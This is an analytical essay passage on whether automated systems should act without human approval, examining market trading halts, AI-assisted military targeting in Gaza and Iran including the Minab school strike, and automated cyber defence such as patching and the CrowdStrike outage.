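Some of the trouble came from the opening. People on the New York Stock Exchange take part in opening trading on volatile days, and by 9.35 the exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Funds were trading while many of the shares they held had no current price on their main exchange, which made the funds harder to value. A supporter of the argument from speed could fairly point out that a human step caused this delay. The delay does not explain everything, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and those shares had opened on time.

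The same late openings kept the market-wide breaker from triggering. The breaker depended on the S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing price for each New York share until that share opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose opening pages appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8 per cent, past the 7 per cent trigger.

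The fund reached its lowest point by 9.35 and was back above its opening price by 9.40, so a 15-minute halt beginning at 9.35 could have delayed the recovery. But the exchanges had chosen the 7 per cent trigger in advance, and the breaker failed because of old data, not because anyone judged that a halt would do harm.

### How the limits work now

The exchanges and a body that regulates brokers run the price bands through a joint committee. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025. Only 10,763, about one in nine, led to a five-minute pause. The others ended within the 15 seconds, which is an encouraging result for short automatic delays. Pauses rose by 22.5 per cent from 8,787 in 2024, but the committee saw no need to change the bands.

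The committee was judging its own scheme, and it did not estimate how many pauses were unnecessary. It also did not explain why pauses between 9.45 a.m. and shortly before the close rose by 30 per cent among smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, when average volatility in smaller companies' shares hardly changed. Other evidence supports the bands, though. A 2026 SEC notice refers to studies by the exchanges and the SEC's own economists which found that the bands dampened volatility.

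Limits can also change how people trade. *Algorithmic Monitoring* describes a "magnet effect" as a market approaches a halt. Traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt may sell just before it and help cause it.

A stricter limit also stops the system more often when nothing is wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured this in a simulated market where language models decided what to trade. One safeguard automatically halted trading after unusually large price movements, with the threshold set in standard deviations, a measure of how unusual a movement is. With 400 agents running on a DeepSeek model, it halted trading 0.6 times per calm hour at a threshold of three standard deviations and 0.2 times at five. With agents running on Google's Gemini, the figures were 2.4 and 1.5, so a threshold that suits one model may halt trading too often with another.

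In the same simulation, limits on each agent's losses prevented the agents from making price shocks worse. The limits worked because an agent that reached its limit stopped trading instead of selling what it held. Selling would have pushed the price down further, much as the fast traders did in 2010 when they reduced their holdings. The paper concludes that the fast safeguard must be a fixed rule outside the language model. This is only a simulation, however, and stopping can do harm in a real market. The firms that stopped trading on 6 May were often the buyers other people needed.

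The bands apply only from 9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but American exchanges plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows temporary bands for overnight trading. The LULD Plan participants expect these bands to start the same day, but overnight trading can legally begin without them.

An exchange can stop all competing firms at once, an advantage that people seeking similar limits on weapons don't have. A firm that pauses alone may lose money to faster rivals, but nobody can trade ahead of anyone else during a market-wide pause.

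## Choosing targets in Gaza and battle plans in US Air Force trials

Knight Capital's software sent orders to the market without human approval. Military targeting software usually only finds possible targets or drafts plans, and a person then approves or rejects them. Many of the targets are buildings that will still be there in an hour, so reaction time matters less than it does for a missile battery. The difficulty is that software can propose targets faster than people can properly check them.

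Armies want this software because they collect far more data than they can look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by Maxar's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. A program can search the images and put a box around anything that looks like a vehicle. Other programs also suggest what to do about it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses Boyd's loop to distinguish these two kinds of tool. Those that gather and display information help people observe and orient, while those that propose actions influence the decision itself, because the person then chooses among options that software has picked.

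### The testimony about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army was using software of that name to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation, published in the linked Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had used AI systems during the war to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to The Conversation, it also described a second program that alerted the military when marked people went home, often to their families, so a wrong mark could kill several people.

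Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the machine had chosen a target or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source says officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. In the Guardian's report of the same officers' testimony, reposted by Ednews, an officer who checked dozens of targets a day says he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

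The sources also said, as Ynet recounts, that the army approved Lavender's extensive use after checking a random sample of its predictions and finding about 90 per cent of them accurate. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking the target's sex catches only the women among them, so a man who had taken over a militant's old phone would pass. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives an error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, but the officers' testimony supports only the 10 per cent figure.

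The 20-second reviews seem to have been at least partly a choice, not just a result of the number of targets. One of Abraham's sources did complain of constant pressure to supply more targets, and The Conversation quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said it was not feasible for people to review every target that AI generated. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 60 targets a day needs only 20 minutes. If half an hour were enough for a proper check, 100 officers could have worked through all 37,000 names in 23 eight-hour days. The army may not have had 100 qualified people to spare, though, and checking the raw intelligence may take much longer than half an hour.

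### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It said that directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions, and that its procedures also require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target.

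Most of the IDF's statement describes its rules, whereas the officers described what people did. An army can require an independent examination that its officers then complete in 20 seconds. The IDF did not say how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected, and either figure would be better evidence of what happened in practice than the directives are.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether officers had to check the machine's reasons and whether the software predicted who was a militant. The second disagreement may be partly about words, since "database" and "prediction system" are both reasonable names for a program that cross-references records and ranks people by the result.

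The IDF confirms that it has the database and that its analysts use such tools to identify targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The number of people marked, the 20 seconds, the check that the target was male and the error rate rest on anonymous testimony. The Guardian's report is not independent corroboration, because Abraham shared his interviews with the newspaper. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the account, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

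The testimony still deserves considerable weight, because the six officers had first-hand experience and some of them described conduct of their own that reflected badly on them. It is weaker evidence of how common the 20-second review was across the army, or how long the practice lasted.

### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The trials compared people and software on the same problems, a comparison missing from the accounts of Gaza.

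In the second trial, in July, crews had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this unaided and had two weeks to build tools to help. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone and was about as accurate. The department also said that 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

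Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the trials, was more guarded in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and the crews produced three in 16 minutes, but said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He expected to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future. By his numbers, the software produced only about three times as many options as the crews, so he and the department were probably counting different things.

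The third trial, in September, set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with six company teams and one from the Air Force. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 per cent of which were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were usable.

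| Trial | Measure | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Time to produce options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds |
| July 2025 | Number of options | 3 | 10 |
| July 2025 | Accuracy | about equal | about equal |
| September 2025 | Time to produce plans | 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| September 2025 | Usable plans | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The July times and numbers of options in the table are Claude's.

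The gap in quality in September came from comparing the best of several tools with people in general. The best human team would presumably have scored higher than 48 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could use.

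Some of this would carry over to a real war. Officers do face unfamiliar problems under stress, and they may forget details that a computer has stored, such as a missile's range. But someone would have to prepare the data again whenever it changed, and the comparison should include that time.

The Air Force scored the plans itself. In its accounts of the trial, it did not explain how its assessors defined a usable plan or whether they knew which plans came from software. Assessors who knew might have scored the software's plans more generously because the service hoped to adopt the tool, or they might have scored them more harshly. The Air Force could easily have avoided this problem by mixing the plans together, removing the names, and having independent officers score them.

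The published accounts also mention no opponent who could react to the plans. The organisers supplied the weather themselves, announcing airfield closures and delays as part of the scenario. The trials therefore support the claim that software can complete one step of the loop faster than people, but they could not show that the faster side wins. To test that, the Air Force would need a second team that could move its forces after seeing the first attack, and would have to count each side's wins.

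Producing plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If each step took people 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or 7 per cent. The Air Force wants software for the other steps too. None of the tools in the September trial was ready for operational use, and Colonel John Ohlund, whom Breaking Defense interviewed, did not present them as replacements for human planners.

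Having many options causes a different problem from having many targets. Two companies in the July trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. A commander needs only one of the 300, so nobody has to check the rest. The danger is that the commander looks only at the three the software ranks highest. With a list of 300 targets, every approval may lead to a strike, so every unchecked mistake matters.

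Better software doesn't remove the need for attention either. A reviewer who sees 97 usable plans out of 100 soon expects the next one to be usable. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems outside human control that draws on 14 expert interviews, finds that people review the output of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the September trial, described some of the software's plans as about 80 per cent solutions and a good starting point. Treating a plan as a starting point is safer, because someone who expects to finish it has to read it.

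### Maven in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. People can select a target the software has found, compare ways of attacking it and order the strike from the same screen. The system also uses a language model from Anthropic to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

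American forces used it heavily in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

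It is harder to establish how much thought people gave each decision. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without making it less rigorous. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. It also quotes Drew Cukor, a former head of the project, as saying that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, if the old team spent 100 staff hours on a target, three went on analysis. A team a hundredth of the size would have one hour in total. Even if software did all the gathering, people would have only a third as long for analysis. The percentages are loose, and software may do some of the analysis well, but the time saved does not all go into closer checking.

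Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes a bolder claim from an interview with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person planned for twice as many targets in two weeks. If this is literally true, that person had 2.4 minutes per target over two 40-hour weeks, which is far too little for proper review. But Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards.

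### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg anonymously.

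The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American database still listed the site as military. Satellite images showed separating walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Before the war, staff fed the old classification into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing such lists now took several minutes instead of hours.

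Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

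Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a somewhat different explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. Reviewers would have looked at the site in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the record without comparing old and new images. Albergotti adds that software could have prevented the strike by making that comparison or searching the internet.

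Defense One (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The site's history only partly supports this. The record had been wrong for about nine years, so slow reviews had missed the mistake too, and an officer who studied the same record for an hour would probably have approved it. The rush mattered because it left people less time to look for new evidence, and the staff cuts left fewer people to look. The officials described many small failures, including heavy reliance on AI.

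United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus told an audience that month that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, given the official policy, but any such decision was based on a false record and did not protect the children.

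Civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced early targeting AI there, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The investigation found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, but the rise alone does not prove that the software caused the increase.

Speed hasn't brought the United States a clear victory either. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The war counts against the idea that the side with faster targeting wins, but one war can't settle the matter, because a slower campaign might have gone worse.

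### Ways to close the gap between proposals and reviewers

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets for one day, 50 of them wrong. A full check takes a trained reviewer an hour and catches four mistakes in five, while a 20-second glance catches none. Each reviewer works eight hours. The main options then compare as follows:

| Approach | Reviewers | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 fully | 125 | 10 |
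| Accept only 200 a day and check them all | 25 | 2 a day, or 10 over five days |
| Check the 200 riskiest, which include 40 of the mistakes | 25 | 18 |
| Check 50 at random | 7 | about 48 |
| Glance at each for 20 seconds | 1 | 50 |

Hiring more reviewers is a more modest step than it may look, since 125 people are a small fraction of the 2,000 in the 2003 team. Finding trained analysts is more likely to be the obstacle, and they would also need new information to review. Ten more people reading the Minab record would have seen the same description of it as a military site. A current satellite image or access to the analyst's 2019 note would have helped more than the extra readers.

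Accepting fewer proposals gives every target a full check but spreads the attack over five days. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and striking only 200 targets a day would have spoiled that plan. This is a strong objection for mobile missile launchers, but a weak one for buildings that have been on a list for years, because the same 25 reviewers could check 1,000 fixed sites in the five working days before a war. A pre-set limit could then block a strike on any site whose latest image is more than, say, six months old. If reviewers fell behind, commanders would lose some targets on the first day, but the remaining strikes could go ahead at full speed.

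Better software can also reduce the number of bad proposals. Drinkall had three language models choose targets in 90 simulated crises. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These were ordinary commercial models from 2024 and 2025, not adapted for military use, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems in use now. The nearly fourfold difference is still a good reason to test each model before trusting its proposals. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed.

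Checking the riskiest targets uses the same staff as limiting proposals and avoids the delay, but it works only if the targets are sorted correctly by risk. If the sorting were no better than chance, the 200 fully checked targets would include only ten of the mistakes, and 42 wrong targets would get through. Sorting by the label in the database would have failed in Minab, because the label itself was wrong. Sorting by the age of the image and the distance to the nearest school would have worked much better. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that targeting officials used images about seven years old. In Gaza, sorting would have saved little work, because every attack on someone at home with his family belongs in the riskiest group.

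Random sampling is good for deciding whether to use a tool. If reviewers check 100 predictions and find ten mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. But reviewers can correct only the mistakes in the sample. That is acceptable for labels on photographs, which someone can fix later, but it is a terrible basis for approving individual strikes.

The best argument for reviewing targets only briefly is that careful people may do worse than the software. One Lavender user said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a grieving soldier. He may have been right about soldiers in the weeks after 7 October 2023, but knowing would require comparing their error rate with Lavender's, and the reported sample measured only Lavender's. Nominal approval also misleads everyone later in the process. A commander who receives a list approved by an officer will assume that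 somebody checked it for mistakes. If the army openly called the process automatic, the commander would know that nobody had checked it.

Mackiewicz recommends mandatory human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. A general duty to verify would change little by itself, since the IDF says it already has one. An effective rule would have to specify what the reviewer must look at, such as a recent image or a second source, and someone would have to count how often reviewers reject a target.

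In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a different kind of limit: a required pause and independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A pause the next day would have come before roughly 12,000 of the first month's 13,000 targets. Stopping every strike would have given Iran time to recover, which no commander would accept lightly. Pausing only strikes on fixed sites with old images would have disrupted the campaign far less, while still guarding against the kind of mistake that killed the children.

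## Defending computer networks without waiting for approval

Military planners can choose when to bomb a building that has been there for years, but in a cyberattack the attacker decides when to start. The attacker's software may find and exploit a weakness within minutes. If the defender's software finds the remedy just as quickly but then waits for a person to approve it, the defender may lose during the wait.

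A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the argument from speed for such contests. The writer argues that an adversary willing to remove human approval will be orders of magnitude faster. The writer applies this only to certain decisions in contests where speed is crucial, and starts with networks because mistakes there put fewer lives at risk than mistaken missile strikes do. The writer concludes that in some of these contests, the review that felt prudent in 2020 is now "the step that ensures we lose".

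The writer also concedes that many reviews achieve nothing. If reviewers cannot verify the software's work, their approval causes delay without improving safety. One example in the essay is a Microsoft programme that ProPublica reported on in 2025. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, it hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

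That is an equally good reason to get rid of the escorts or to hire ones who understand the code. The writer accepts both remedies. An organisation should either make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admit that the machine is deciding and design its controls accordingly.

Checking work often takes much less effort than doing it. A program might search a million lines of code for a flaw and then write a ten-line repair, which an engineer can read and try on a spare machine without repeating the search. The essay is therefore less convincing in its claim that reviewers must either redo the software's work, which defeats much of the purpose of using software, or fail to provide a real check.

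### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The essay takes its timing figures from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The site measures the time from the publication of a software flaw to the first known attack that uses it. According to the essay, the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026.

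The essay's next two milestones, one hour (later in 2026) and one minute (by 2028), are projections. An early version of the Zero Day Clock site made its projections by fitting an exponential curve to the yearly medians. Such a curve falls by the same proportion every year, whatever attackers and defenders do. To get from 771 days in 2018 to one minute in 2028, it has to fall by about three quarters each year.

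Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives the yearly figures as of May 2026. The last column below is a rough calculation from the dates.

| Year in the flaw's ID | Exploited flaws | Median gap (days) | Average gap (days) | Longest gap possible by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 8.4 years |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 5.4 years |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 3.4 years |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 1.4 years |
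| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 4 months |

The recent gaps are short partly because there has not been time for longer ones to occur. A 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028 will not be added to the 2026 row until then. Suppose attackers' habits never change, and of every 100 flaws they eventually exploit, they first use 40 within a month and another 12 in each of the next five years. The median gap is then about 11 months. But a median calculated at the end of the first month would include only the first 40 flaws, and would appear to be a matter of days.

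The oldest rows have the opposite problem. One of the site's sources is a list of exploited flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in November 2021. The site treats the date CISA added a flaw to the list as the date of exploitation, so a flaw that attackers used within a week in 2018 could appear with a gap of more than three years. The site takes earlier dates from a database of exploit code where it can, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

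Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, makes several further criticisms. The site defined its end point as confirmed exploitation in one place and as the availability of an exploit in another. It also counted 320 flaws from 2024 that attackers had exploited by the day of publication, while the database that Jericho works on had 89. Jericho has an interest in promoting that rival database, and admits that proving the data skewed would require the site's raw data. But the 2026 average rose from 1.6 days when Jericho wrote in March to 2.4 days in May, as one would expect if slower cases were still arriving. The May figure is above the one-day mark that the essay treats as already passed. With only 44 flaws, the rise could also be chance.

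Garrity (2026) works for VulnCheck, which supplies some of the clock's data, but his *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* groups flaws by when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. For the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, the median gap was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Much the same records can therefore give a median of zero or 80 days, depending on the grouping. The fall to 80 may be partly due to the 45 per cent rise in the number of published flaws over six months, since new flaws can have only short gaps.

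Other figures from VulnCheck show little sign of a collapse. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in 2025 attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of the flaws by the day of publication, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell back to 23.43 per cent. About 200 newly published flaws came under attack within 31 days, and Garrity's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025 are 196 and 194. He warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the 2026 numbers may rise. They also end in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

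Even an accurate clock would measure only the time to the first attack anywhere, which may come long before an attack on any particular network. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty program, and attackers break into 100 of them a day, chosen at random, starting the day the flaw is published. An organisation that takes nine days to install the repair has a 9 per cent chance of a break-in. If it saves a day by dropping human approval, the chance falls to 8 per cent. The organisation has to weigh this gain against the risk that an unreviewed repair breaks something.

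Faster approval can't stop attacks that come before a software repair, or patch, exists. In *M-Trends 2026*, the security firm Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 came on average seven days before the software maker released a patch (Kutscher, 2026).

### How long attackers stay inside

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its detection. In 2025 the median rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage. Mandiant (2026) bases these figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks during the year, so they leave out break-ins that nobody noticed and those that organisations handled without its help.

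If an intruder has been in a network for 14 days when an alarm goes off, and an analyst takes an hour to approve disconnecting them, the approval adds 0.3 per cent to the intruder's stay. An alarm that goes off a day earlier saves 24 times as much time as removing the approval step.

The same report has a better figure for supporters of automatic defence. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which may then demand a ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, too short for anyone to review anything properly. However, Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The 22 seconds therefore measures a transfer that people arranged beforehand, not the time the second group needs to steal or destroy anything.

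The change still matters because a security team can no longer count on a few quiet hours after a minor infection. Kutscher advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This is a good reason to isolate an infected machine quickly, but it has little to do with how fast an organisation approves patches.

He also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, but attackers have had more capable models since then.

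### Where the defenders' time goes

Slow patching does damage. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, exploiting software flaws overtook using stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way into a network. SecurityWeek (2026) adds that the median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations patched only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 per cent.

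The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records to the study. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that, in these records, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. The two medians probably differ because an organisation can repair half its computers in nine days and still need six weeks for the last few.

Abbasi attributes the growing backlog to volume. The number of cases, each one listed flaw on one system, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, even though defenders closed more cases than ever. This suggests that the problem is mainly one of capacity.

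Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for any process that depends on people to sort the cases, fixed times for changing systems, and approvals. Abbasi concludes that only autonomous repair can close the gap. Qualys sells a system for autonomous repair. The published figures don't establish that such repair is necessary, because they don't separate the time taken by approval from the time taken by testing, scheduling and installation, or compare organisations that require approval with those that don't. Defenders also became faster each year from 2022 to 2024, so the process had not reached a fixed limit in those years.

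How much time an organisation would save by removing approval depends on what happens after that step. Suppose a patch arrives on Monday. Staff test it until Wednesday, a manager approves it on Thursday, and staff install it on Saturday night, when the organisation allows changes. Dealing with computers that were switched off takes until the following Wednesday, nine days after the patch arrived. Without the manager's approval, the patch would be ready a day earlier but would still wait for Saturday. If the organisation allowed changes on Thursday night, it could save two days and keep the approval step. Removing approval could save much more time at an organisation where a committee meets once a fortnight to approve changes. An organisation can tell which kind of delay it has only by recording the date of each step.

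CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June requiring federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly while deferring work on lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time left to fix them. The deadline depends on four criteria, as summarised by Garrity: whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it allows and whether the system is exposed to the public. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

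Three days is a tight deadline for testing and installation, but it leaves plenty of time for an hour of human review. Deferring fixes for less dangerous flaws also gives people more time to do that review properly.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program that watches for signs of an attack. It released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, which is under 1 per cent of all Windows machines but an average of about 109,000 for each minute before the update was withdrawn.

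CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a Rapid Response Content file, a type of file that tells the program what suspicious behaviour to look for. These files skipped the stages so that the company could respond to new threats at what it called "operational speed".

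According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the specification for these files listed 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read it. The July file set a condition for the 21st value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing value. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also built for 21 values. The company had relied on testing from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

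A person reviewing the file would probably have approved it too, since it matched the specification and the checker had found no problems. Loading it on a single ordinary computer would have exposed the fault almost at once.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, someone had to apply the fix by hand on each affected Windows computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The number of Windows copies of Falcon online was back to more than 97 per cent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so a smaller share of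 the crashed computers had recovered by each date.

Releasing the update so quickly had very little benefit. The update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that it was needed to stop an attack already under way. If the company had sent the file to 1,000 computers first and automatically halted the release when those computers stopped reporting, it would have crashed 1,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

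CrowdStrike has since adopted this approach. It releases new files to a small group and then to successively larger ones, observing the results at each stage, and customers can choose when to receive them. This works without anyone having to read every file. A ten-minute wait is long enough to catch an immediate crash but not a fault that appears overnight. During a fast-spreading attack, the company might reasonably accept that risk to get files out sooner.

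### Which actions can go ahead without approval

The writer in The Cipher Brief wants rules that distinguish actions by whether they are reversible and whether their effects are contained. A simple version would let software act at once if the action affects little and people can fully undo it, and require approval otherwise.

The CrowdStrike failure shows that reversibility and containment both need to be defined carefully. The company reversed its faulty update within 78 minutes, but its customers were still repairing computers days later, so an action is reversible only if people can also undo its consequences. Each crash was contained in that it disabled only one computer, but millions of computers crashing together caused the damage.

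Isolating one laptop usually passes the test. Security software cuts the laptop off from everything except the security team's own connection, and the team can later restore access through it. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm an attacker would do while the software waited for a person, and *C* the cost of isolating the laptop by mistake. Acting at once is better if

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(H + C)

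Suppose isolating a computer by mistake wastes two hours of an employee's work, worth $100, and waiting half an hour during a real attack costs $20,000 on average. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 200 is real, which would be true even if 99 out of 100 alarms were false.

The answer changes if the laptop controls equipment in an operating theatre, or if a faulty rule isolates 5,000 laptops at once. The organisation can exclude critical machines and set a limit of, say, 20 automatic isolations an hour. But a fast-spreading attack will reach that limit just when isolation is most useful, so someone must be on duty who can raise it quickly enough to pass the latency test. The team should also practise restoring a laptop. If isolation cuts the connection that carries the restore command, someone will have to walk to the machine.

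Shutting down a hospital's network is a much harder case. Staff can switch the network back on, but they can't undo the hours when doctors couldn't see test results or nurses couldn't check patients' allergies. Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $2 million and waiting for a decision during a real attack costs $3 million. By the same formula, the software should act alone only if the alarm has more than a 40 per cent chance of being real, though money is a poor measure of harm to patients. A manager who knows that three operations are in progress has information that the security software probably lacks.

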